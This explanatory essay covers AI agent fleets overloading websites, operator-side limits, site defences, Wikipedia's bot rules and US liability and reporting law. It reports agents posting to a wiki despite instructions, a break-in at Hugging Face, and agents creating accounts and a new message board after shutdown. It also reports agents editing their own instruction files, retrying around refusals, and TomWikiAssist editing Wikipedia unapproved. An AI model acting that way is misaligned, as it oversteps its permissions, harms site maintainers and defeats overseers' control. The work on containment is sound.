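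Reading and writing need separate caps. The agent that fills in museum opening hours may have to read hundreds of pages an hour, but a cap of 12 edits an hour would still limit its damage to the worst-case figure. The operator can't rely on the model to be more careful when it writes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that one version was sound and the other had a flaw that should have made the agent refuse or ask a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both versions correctly in 59.5% of the pairs.

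The models refused 63% of the flawed tasks that would change something and 62% of the flawed tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. These models predate the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But across the generations tested, models that completed more tasks did not reliably get better at declining flawed ones.

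### Permissions that expire

An operator can give an agent a key or login that expires after a set time unless somebody renews it, so a forgotten agent eventually loses access. If access expires after 30 days, the forgotten agent that checks a rental site every half hour would make at most 1,440 visits before being cut off, instead of about 17,500 a year.

An expired key also stops any scheduled jobs and background programs that depend on it, including forgotten ones. The agent can still reach public pages, which need no key, but the operator can set an expiry date on its outgoing connection to a site instead.

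Letting an agent's permission renew automatically, or letting the agent renew it, would defeat the purpose of having it expire. People tend to approve requests without thinking, but they will probably consider a renewal request more carefully if it includes facts, such as that the agent has made 1,440 visits and that its owner last read the results three weeks ago. Permission that expires in the middle of a job can leave work half finished, so the agent needs a warning early enough to save its progress.

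### One limit for the whole fleet

One request a second is a considerate rate for a single agent. If 200 agents each keep to it, the site receives 200 requests a second, even though none has exceeded its limit. The operator therefore needs one limit per destination that all agents share. Operators usually do this by sending all the agents' traffic through a gateway that keeps one token bucket for each site. If each bucket allows one request a second, each of the 200 agents gets a turn every 200 seconds on average.

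Giving each agent a fixed two-hundredth of the allowance would be simpler, but it wastes the shares of idle agents, and the combined limit grows whenever a supervising program starts more agents. The gateway should also refuse traffic if its counter fails. Otherwise the limit disappears during the kind of breakdown it is meant for.

When an operator limits requests per destination, the destination should be whatever system can break, which isn't always a single web address. A website, its API and its search function may all depend on one database. For slow queries, capping the number open at once works better than capping the number per hour. A fleet limited to two open queries can keep at most two of the database's workers busy, however long each query takes.

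HiveMind adjusts this kind of cap while the agents run. It raises the cap by half a request after each interval in which answers arrive quickly, and halves it when answers become slow or fail. A cap of eight falls to four after one error and needs eight good intervals to recover. The method comes from the rules that keep internet connections from overloading the network. HiveMind runs on one machine, so a fleet spread over several would need a shared counter. Even a fleet-wide cap would leave out agents that belong to other people, and only the site's operator can count those.

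### Growing a fleet gradually

A successful trial with one agent can miss an error rate that would cause many bad edits across a fleet. If a person checks n edits and finds no bad ones, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 1% after 300 clean edits. At that rate, a fleet of 200 agents that makes 288,000 edits a day could produce 2,880 bad ones. To be fairly sure of fewer than 100 a day, the operator would have to check about 8,600 edits and find no mistakes.

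Few operators will check that many, so it is safer to add agents in steps and look for problems after each step. Some faults also appear only at scale, since a lone agent can't copy a teammate's mistake and will seldom overload a site. If the operator doubles the fleet at each step, it grows from one agent to 200 in eight steps, and a site never has to handle more than about twice the traffic it handled at the previous step.

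### Agents that stop by themselves

External limits matter less if the agent makes a safe stop, meaning it ends or pauses a task it can't properly complete and says so. If it stops without saying so, a supervising program may treat the stop as a crash and start a replacement. In Liu and colleagues' test, agents facing a flawed task held back without explaining themselves in 17.8% of cases.

The easiest method is to tell the agent when to quit. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, using 12 models and 144 risky, vaguely worded scenarios with simulated tools. Telling the agent only that it could quit raised its safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listing situations in which it had to quit raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

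The loss in helpfulness would probably be larger in everyday work. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the scenarios and stayed about as helpful as before, but its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. An agent that quit ordinary tasks so readily would leave many of them unfinished. The smaller Llama models hardly responded to the instruction.

An operator can also ask the model regularly whether it can still succeed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded complete runs by five models and then replayed them step by step. At each step they asked the model how much more of its budget the task would need, or whether finishing had become impossible. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have ended some runs that later succeeded, lowering the success rate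 by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

This is a good deal for an operator who pays by the token, but it is less reassuring as protection for websites, because the models recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues also didn't test the rule on live runs, where the repeated questions would use extra tokens.

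Training an agent to stop may work better than asking it to. OpenAI plans to reward its models for stopping safely, and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes one way to do this for reasoning problems. A wrong answer scores −1 and admitting failure scores 0. If a correct answer scores 1, trying to answer scores better on average than admitting failure only when the chance of success is more than one half.

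However, training can't reward a model for giving up if it almost never does. The method therefore takes failed attempts, replaces the final answer with an admission that the model can't solve the problem, and trains on both versions. The model can then learn that admitting failure scores better than giving a wrong answer after the same reasoning. These problems involved no tools, so it is still unknown whether such a model would also leave a struggling website alone.

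Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can easily learn to judge whether it can still finish a task, but that the training can also easily go wrong. Training on examples raised a small model's accuracy at making this judgment about puzzles from 25.5% to about 90%. When they used only rewards, the model either called everything impossible or produced invalid answers. Models trained on one kind of task also kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, so an agent that has learned to give up on impossible puzzles may not give up on an impossible task on a wiki.

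### Which limits have been tested on agents?

Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of enforced limits. Their system divides a task into fixed steps and gives each step a single allowance of tokens. Before every model call, it sets aside the most tokens the call could use, so the total can't exceed the budget. Part of the budget goes into a shared recovery pool for steps that fail. A restart or a new agent name doesn't refill this pool.

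When a tool returned huge amounts of useless text, these limits cut token use by up to 77%. Chen and colleagues designed the system to protect against attackers, but a token budget limits accidental waste in the same way. In simulated customer service where nothing went wrong, agents with the limits completed about as many tasks as agents without them: 76% in both cases with one model, and 86% compared with 83% with another.

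The limits helped less in the tests most like an ordinary outage. When up to four tool calls per task ended in artificial timeouts, the limits saved at most about 5% of the tokens, perhaps because four errors seldom start a long loop. Under the heaviest version of another attack, which filled the agent's record with irrelevant text, agents with limits completed 43% of their tasks, compared with 57% for agents without them. Token budgets seem to stop few tasks from being completed when tasks need about as many tokens as expected, but to stop more when something makes legitimate work longer.

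The evidence for HiveMind is weaker, because Agyemang and colleagues mainly used simulated agents and a simulated server. When agents competed for the API, HiveMind cut the share that failed from 72–100% to 0–18%. But the simulated agents gave up at the first serious error unless HiveMind retried for them, which may make running without it look worse than it is in practice. With retries turned off, 64% of the agents failed, and with only a cap on open requests, 82% did. Smaller differences mean little, since the full system lost 18% of the agents in one test of this scenario and none in another. The tests also counted surviving agents and didn't measure the load on the server.

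For coding agents, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) combined permission rules with purpose-built tools. The combination reduced violations, such as changing more than the user asked for, by up to 52% without hurting task performance.

| Limit | Source of the evidence | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, retry budget, expiring permission, gradual growth | Borrowed from ordinary software engineering | No figure for AI agents |
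| Backoff, circuit breaker, cap on open requests | Ordinary software, plus simulated agents (Agyemang and colleagues) | None: more simulated agents finished |
| Token allowance with a shared recovery pool | AI agents on simulated customer tasks (Chen and colleagues) | None overall in normal use, 14 points under the heaviest attack |
| Permission rules with purpose-built tools | AI coding agents (*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*) | None reported |
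| Separate cap on writing | Indirect: models are no more careful when they write (Liu and colleagues) | No figure |
| Stopping when the model judges a task impossible | Replayed runs of AI agents (Lin and colleagues) | 1.6 to 4.2 points |
| Instructions to quit | AI agents with simulated tools (Bonagiri and colleagues) | Helpfulness fell by 0.03 out of 3 |

The limits borrowed from ordinary software engineering should still cap how many requests an agent can get through. A token bucket lets through at most b + r × t requests whether a model or a simple script sends them, provided that software outside the agent does the counting. But engineers can't predict from ordinary software how an agent will act once a limit stops it.

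### How limits fail

Some limits exist only in the agent's instructions. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini went over budget in 32.8% of tasks even though it received explicit cost information. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that models did not reliably make fewer tool calls as prices rose, although they could see the price and the remaining budget. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw agents can even edit the files that contain their operating instructions.

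Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules for coding agents with a gate, a program that blocks forbidden requests. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. Without the gate, such requests reached the practice service in 7 of 45 cases. The samples are small, and the experiment can't show whether the written rules changed how often agents tried to cross a boundary, because Dhuri's script had an error.

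The written rules lowered one agent's score on hidden tests from 99% to 68%. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks, and the agent, Codex CLI, followed the one that led it to add features nobody had asked for.

Instructions can still help a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that the scaffold and standing instructions of its coding product made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. That result concerns break-ins and doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the scaffold. It suggests that operators can use instructions to make bad behaviour rarer and enforced limits to contain the rest.

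A limit can also reset when an agent restarts. If each session allows 100 edits and lasts 20 minutes, and a supervising program starts a new session as soon as one ends, the fleet can make 7,200 edits a day for every agent it keeps running. The operator has to keep one count for the whole task and store it where the agent can't reset it, as with the recovery pool in Chen and colleagues' system.

Budgets set per agent leave a similar gap when agents can start helpers. If an agent starts three helpers and each of those starts three more, all with full budgets, the group has 13 budgets instead of one. Docker's run-wide budget avoids this by counting every agent's use toward one shared total. Its documentation also describes named budgets, which apply only to agents that opt into them.

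Finally, refusing an agent's request may not stop it from trying again or looking for another way to finish its task. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in a locked-down environment. Runs that hit a blocked network connection had an average of 10.5 such refusals, compared with 1.4 in runs that lacked a necessary privilege. Some of the repeats may have come from ordinary programs that retry downloads automatically.

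The operator can count refusals and pause an agent after the third or fourth. It also helps if the refusal message says that the limit is deliberate, that the agent should not look for an alternative, and that it can stop and report the problem without this counting as a failure. A clear message won't stop every agent from trying another route, so the limit itself has to apply to the destination however the agent reaches it.

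### Shutting down completely

Ending an agent's session may leave its helpers, scheduled jobs and background programs running. In OpenClaw, for example, scheduled jobs can run in sessions separate from the agent's main one.

The quickest way to stop a whole fleet of agents is to block its outgoing traffic and cancel its keys, which also cuts off programs that nobody remembers. The operator can then stop the supervising program, so that it doesn't replace the agents, and after that the agents, their helpers and whatever they left running. The operator also needs to check queued tasks and saved notes, because a new agent may use them to resume the work. To confirm that nothing is still running, the operator has to watch the traffic for longer than the longest gap between scheduled runs, since a daily job can go 23 hours without sending anything.

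Giving each fleet separate keys makes it easier to cut off one fleet without interrupting others. Many of OpenAI's research environments used the same login for the company's package store, and cancelling a shared login interrupts everyone who depends on it. When the store broke down in July 2026, responders took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They also found a user account that agents had created for themselves, which would have remained after the agents stopped.

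Within a day of the tests resuming, agents had improvised a new message board on the rebuilt store. The rebuild had removed the old messages and closed some routes, but the agents still had very hard tasks and rarely gave up on them. Restarting should therefore be a separate decision, made by someone who can say what has changed since the shutdown. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building tools to halt all tests of one type, or all agents of one kind, at once.

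An operator can find out how long a shutdown takes by practising on a small fleet. If a shutdown takes 20 minutes, 200 agents that each send one request a second will send another 240,000 requests before they stop.

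## What can websites do, and who should bear the cost?

A site's operator has to handle the combined load from everyone's agents, whatever limits the agents' operators have set. Most defences refuse some requests, and all of them also turn away harmless people or programs.

### Refusing some of the work

Websites usually defend themselves with a rate limit for each client, which they identify by network address. The same limit can be too strict for some users and too lenient for others. A university may send everyone's requests from one address, so if the limit is 60 requests a minute, 500 people there get one request each about every eight minutes. A fleet of agents spread over 1,000 addresses can send 60,000 requests a minute without exceeding the limit.

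The operator of an overloaded server can also choose which requests to refuse first. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 60 from people and 60 from programs. If it refuses requests at random, about ten requests from people fail each second. If it refuses programs first, no requests from people fail, but a third of those from programs do. Operators need to choose the order of priority carefully. In May 2026, the Wikidata Query Service's database treated its own updates like any other request and refused the ones it needed most. Low-priority users may also get very little service while the overload lasts, and agents that use ordinary browsers are hard to tell from people.

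The query service's published rules also limit each client to 60 seconds of processing time per minute. A client that sends a one-minute query every ten seconds would otherwise keep six of the database's workers busy, but the limit reduces that to one on average. The server can't measure a query's processing time until it has run the query, so it deducts the time afterwards and refuses further queries until the client has waited long enough. A scholar with ten one-minute queries has to spread them over ten minutes, which is a minor inconvenience. But a scraper with 100 addresses gets 100 allowances, more than enough to overwhelm a small database.

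A proof-of-work check makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the site answers. Anubis, a free program that many small sites adopted in 2025, sends the browser a piece of text. The browser must find a number that, when combined with the text and put through a scrambling function, gives a result starting with a set number of zeros. The only way to find it is by trial and error. If the result must start with four zeros in base 16, this takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average, while the site can check the answer with a single calculation. The browser then receives a pass that lasts for days.

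A proof-of-work check costs a determined operator very little. If each check takes one second of processor time and a fleet needs a new pass for each of a million visits, the total is about 278 hours, or roughly $14 at five cents an hour. The check mainly stops simple scrapers that can't run the code on a page. It also stops harmless archiving programs and people who have switched scripts off, and it slows old phones far more than it slows a data centre.

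A site that requires a login can limit each account and may have an address to write to if something goes wrong. But many people who want to read a single page will leave, and some have good reasons not to want a record of what they read. A reasonable compromise is to leave ordinary pages open and require a login only for those that put the most load on the server, such as searches and comparisons of old versions. Agents can fill in registration forms too, so new accounts should start with low limits.

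Closing a site to open editing, as the maintainers of DseWiki and the Python wiki did, stops the clutter but also keeps out the people the site is for. A daily cap on edits might have been enough for DseWiki, which had received about 20 edits in a decade. With a cap of 20 a day, the agents could have made at most about 840 edits in six weeks instead of nearly 17,000, and a moderator who could delete 100 pages a day would have kept up easily. But the agents would probably have reached the cap every day, so a person who wanted to edit the wiki that June would have had to wait. A site can also hold edits from new accounts until somebody approves them, which hides the clutter from readers but still requires a moderator to look through it.

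### Asking programs to behave

A site can also ask programs to stay out of parts of it by listing those parts in a file called robots.txt, which sites have used since 1994. Programs can ignore the file, and its formal specification, published in 2022, warns that it is no substitute for real access control.

Robots.txt was designed for crawlers, and not all companies apply it to agents. Google's documentation says that its programs generally ignore the file when a user has asked for the page. This is reasonable when someone wants to see one page now, but less so when an agent with a standing instruction opens the same page 48 times a day.

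A "retry after" reply specifies how long a client should wait before trying again. A server that needs 150 seconds to clear its queue could set that wait for new clients, but it should vary the times so that they don't all retry at the same time. The waits also have to be realistic, or developers will override them, as the developer of QuickStatements did when Wikidata's servers specified waits of up to six hours.

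MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, has a request parameter called maxlag that helps bots avoid adding load when the servers are struggling. A bot can add "maxlag=5" to a request so that the server refuses it if the copies of the database are more than five seconds behind. When the server refuses, it returns an error with the current delay, and the bot waits before trying again. Because the bot itself has to add the parameter, a program whose author has never heard of maxlag keeps sending requests at full speed, as scrapers did in May 2026.

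Voluntary signals to slow down can reward the clients that ignore them. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 60 from compliant programs and 60 from noncompliant ones. If the compliant programs slow down to 40, the overload ends and the noncompliant ones still get all 60 of their requests answered. If more noncompliant programs arrive, the compliant ones have to slow down again. A site's operator can correct this by blocking clients that return too early and making each block last longer than the wait the client skipped.

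An agent's scaffold can wait automatically when a website sends a "retry after" reply, but a script the agent wrote earlier and left running will wait only if it contains code to do so.

### Identifying an agent's operator

All these defences would work better if sites knew who was sending the requests. Programs normally declare a name in a line called the User-Agent, and the Wikimedia Foundation asks companies to follow its policy on these names as well as its rules for APIs and crawlers. Novaknown points out that when traffic has no usable name, engineers have little choice but to use broad blocks that also affect legitimate users. But a declared name is easy to fake, so the account names on DseWiki that referred to OpenAI were only weak evidence of who ran the accounts.

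A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. The operator's software signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the name of the site being visited and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Someone who copies a signed request can't use it on another site or after it expires, and can't sign a new one without the secret key.

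The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the method in 2025. Companies began to use it while the standard was still a draft. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare and Amazon can check signatures for the websites they serve. Large sites and customers of those companies benefit more than a volunteer with one server, who has to install and maintain the check. It is unclear what share of agents' requests were signed by late 2026, but sites can't yet assume that an unsigned request comes from a person.

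A valid signature proves only who holds the key, so a runaway agent's requests would pass the check too. But signatures would let a site give a company one allowance for all its agents, so the fleet with 1,000 addresses would get 60 requests a minute instead of 60,000. They would also give the site's operator somebody to contact. DseWiki's moderator began deleting pages on 2 June, almost three weeks before the heavy editing stopped, and could have used that time to complain to OpenAI.

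That would have required OpenAI's agents to sign their edits, even though they weren't supposed to make any. An operator can ensure that edits are signed by signing requests at the gateway that carries all of its agents' traffic, including that of their background programs. If the agents can reach the internet by another route, the requests they send that way will be unsigned, and those are the ones for which a site most needs signatures.

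If sites refused all unsigned programs, a student with a small script might need permission from a large network company to read public pages. It would be fairer to give signed clients higher limits and let everyone else continue with lower ones.

Members of Congress have proposed making agents easier to identify. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would give NIST, the US standards agency, a year to write standards for recognising agents and finding out who is behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies that bid for federal contracts to meet them. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). Most of the recorded damage has come from agents that went unnoticed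 inside laboratories, and a registry of consumer agents would do little to prevent that.

### Wikipedia's rules for tireless editors

Wikipedia's volunteers worked out rules for automated editors long before AI agents existed. On the English Wikipedia, a bot's operator applies on a public page and explains what the bot will change and how fast. If a group of experienced volunteers finds the plan reasonable, the bot does a limited trial, often about 50 edits, which anyone can inspect. Approval then covers only the task in the application. A bot doing non-urgent work should edit about once every ten seconds. Administrators can block a malfunctioning bot immediately, and many bots have a page that other editors can use to switch them off.

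The policy also makes a bot's operator responsible for repairing any damage the bot does. On most other websites, that work falls to whoever maintains the site.

Even if all 50 edits in a trial are good, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. At one edit every ten seconds, that would mean more than 500 bad edits a day. The trial can catch obvious faults, but after that the scheme relies on other editors to notice problems and on the operator to respond.

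In early 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia without going through any of this. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial company, who thought Wikipedia lacked important material that the agent could add. According to the agent's own blog, it had been told to edit Wikipedia but chose the articles itself, and it made changes for weeks without human approval.

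Editors identified it as an AI agent in early March and blocked it indefinitely for running an unapproved bot. A post on the agent's blog said that the block was within the rules, since the agent had been editing "at scale" without approval, but that the edits were accurate and had sources. Even if they were, somebody had to check them, and editors then discussed at length how to deal with the account.

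One editor also tried a "kill switch", a piece of text meant to stop any agent running on Anthropic's Claude models, but it failed. The account block was more reliable because Wikipedia's servers enforced it regardless of how the model responded to the text it read.

On 20 March, Wikipedia adopted a much stricter policy that prohibits using language models to write or rewrite article content, except to suggest copyedits to an editor's own writing and to help with translations. The old bot rules would have been hard to apply to an agent that chose its own articles, because reviewers could learn little from a trial on museum opening hours about how the same agent would edit a biography. The ban avoids this problem but also keeps out any agent that could have done the job well.

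A small site can copy some of these rules, such as a speed limit and a short trial, but it won't have the large group of volunteers who enforce them. Even on Wikipedia, which has thousands of active editors, TomWikiAssist ran for weeks before anyone identified it.

### Who pays at present

Deckelmann, the Wikimedia executive who published the foundation's findings about OpenAI's agents, says that volunteers "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents", Novaknown reports. The foundation is funded largely by donations, so its donors pay for the extra servers and staff time. Deckelmann wrote in her blog post that AI companies are passing the burden on to everyone else, including smaller organisations, and that their agents' behaviour should not become the "new normal" for people who maintain the open web, according to Muncaster.

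On the day Wikimedia published its findings, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in an interview that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI offers. Greig quotes the remark alongside the foundation's complaint, but the interview was about AI in general. Altman may be right that the benefits exceed the harm, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the harm. If agents are worth so much, the companies that sell them can afford to compensate the sites the agents damage.

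There is a case for websites bearing some of the cost. Sites such as Wikipedia invite programs to use their data, and the readers they want to reach include people who get answers through agents. Wikimedia also knew for years that its query service was fragile. It already sells companies high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise. Such payments are a sensible way to cover planned use, but an agent that nobody meant to send to Wikipedia won't go through a paid service.

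The agent's operator should bear most of the cost of accidental floods of requests, because it can prevent them most easily. One shared request limit at the operator's gateway protects every site its agents visit. Without it, each site needs its own defences, and each defence inconveniences some legitimate users.

### OpenAI's notices and review

By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company is starting with cases where its models may have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available or otherwise harmed somebody's website. The last group includes "agent spam", OpenAI's term for posts on other people's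 sites that may alter information there and need cleaning up.

These criteria are broad, and Novaknown adds that OpenAI may send a notice even when it can't tell whether the data its agents reached was public. The total may therefore include organisations that suffered no damage. It could also be too low, because OpenAI is still searching. Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI notified it.

The review works backwards, month by month, from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI expects it to take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Three months at the reported $500,000 a day would cost about $45 million. Much of this pays for reconstructing events from 50 petabytes of records. Keeping a running count of how many agents contacted each site would have cost far less, though it would not have covered everything the company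 now has to investigate.

A notice helps the site's operator work out what happened, but the operator still has to check the records and repair the damage. If each of 100 organisations spent 20 hours on this, the total would be 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Notices that arrive months later may be hard to check, because many sites delete server records after a few weeks or months. OpenAI has helped with some repairs. After its agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites in 53 known instances, the company worked with those sites to remove most of the images.

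OpenAI said in September that the public had not heard about DseWiki sooner because the company had treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in research publications, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised to publish a framework for disclosing such cases and said it was talking with dozens of government agencies about the matter. Research publications were a poor way to warn the people affected, since the moderator of a small wiki in Graz had no reason to read them.

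### How far existing law reaches

In the United States, the closest precedents for server overload come from trespass to chattels, an old legal claim that covers interference with someone's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, which ran an auction comparison website, sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge in California still ordered it to stop while the case continued, partly because the combined load could harm eBay if others did the same.

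California's Supreme Court took a narrower view of the claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent six emails criticizing the company to thousands of Intel's staff. The emails did not damage or slow down Intel's computers, and the court ruled 4–3 that the staff's lost time was not an injury to the computers. To win such a case, the owner must show that the messages or requests impaired the system or threatened to.

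Under this test, a four-day disruption of a database should count as an injury if the site's operator can prove whose requests caused it. The hours that volunteers spend deleting pages might not count. DseWiki would have a better argument than Intel did because the agents changed what was stored on the wiki, but it would first have to show that American law applied to an Austrian site.

Trespass also requires an intentional act. Bidder's Edge chose to send requests to eBay, whereas OpenAI told its agents not to post anything. A court might decide that deliberately running the agents is enough, but neither case settles this.

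The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a worse fit. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not try to bring such a charge over the recent break-ins. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees, arguing that companies can no longer say they don't know what their agents might do. That argument has become stronger with each incident. But the law is even harder to apply to overload, because an agent usually doesn't need permission to load a public page.

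Ordinary state law on negligence may be more useful. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that these laws are flexible enough to deal with AI agents, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. Ohm also pointed to the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. However, American courts are often reluctant to award compensation for negligence when the only loss is financial, such as a higher server bill.

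Even when a site can prove its losses, it may not know whom to sue. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents show how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the customer who deploys it. The laboratory cases are simpler because OpenAI both developed and deployed the models. If a personal agent misbehaves, its owner may have given a careless instruction, the company may have set no limit, or both.

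### Proposals in Congress

Republican senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, argued that agents are products and that makers who build them recklessly should be responsible. On 1 October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. According to the fullest description, in the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly letting it cause hacking damage through recklessness. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

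The bill's sponsors describe it as a response to hacking. It might also cover some floods of requests, because the existing law counts impaired availability as damage. But a site's operator would still have to show that whoever ran the agents was reckless, which would be difficult if they had set sensible limits that failed to catch a fault.

An earlier bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would let people bring federal product-liability claims when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Senators have also discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In *Democrat rolls out AI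 liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reports that a House bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Websites are typically third parties, since they have no contract with the company whose agents visit them.

Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. This would help sites, which can't see inside an AI company to prove it was careless. The usual objection is that strict liability could discourage useful products. Most Republicans at the hearing stressed innovation and competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. The White House prefers existing liability law to new rules, but the experts Eastland spoke to doubt that existing law is strong enough.

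None of these proposals would help the smallest sites much. If DseWiki's moderator spent 40 hours on the clean-up, a claim at $40 an hour would be worth $1,600, less than most lawyers would charge to bring it. A company could instead offer a fixed payment with each notice about agent spam or an outage, without arguing over fault. These payments would cost little compared with a review at $500,000 a day, though the company would need some way to reject false claims.

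### Does an accidental outage have to be reported?

Three sets of rules require, or will soon require, large AI developers to report certain incidents to a government. The rules define these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and disasters.

| Rules | Incidents that developers have to report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
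| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or tampering with a model that causes death or injury, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours |

The Wikidata outage would probably not have qualified under any of them, even if OpenAI's agents had caused all of it. Nobody was hurt, and the engineers restored the service. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The EU code is broader, but it requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible, and it would be hard to argue that the outage of Wikidata's public query service was either. A similar flood at a hospital or a payment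 system could qualify if it led to serious harm.

The European Commission received an incident report about DseWiki. That doesn't show that the code required one, since a company may report a case as a precaution. The flood of edits alone fits the definitions poorly, but the agents' other behaviour there gave OpenAI more reason to report.

On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force also made a much broader demand. It told companies that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", Eastland reports, and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. The statement may influence companies that depend on the government's goodwill, but it doesn't define "incident" or specify whom they have to tell.

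OpenAI's criteria for notices come closer to what websites need, because they include impaired availability and unwanted posts. They also call for notifying the affected site, whereas the three sets of rules mainly require reports to officials. A law could adopt similar criteria and give a company, say, two weeks to notify a site after learning that its agents disrupted it. The law would also need a minimum size for reportable disruptions, or companies would have to report every duplicate edit. A reasonable threshold for a small site would be far too low for a large one, since 400 unwanted pages a day overwhelmed DseWiki's moderator but would hardly affect Wikipedia.
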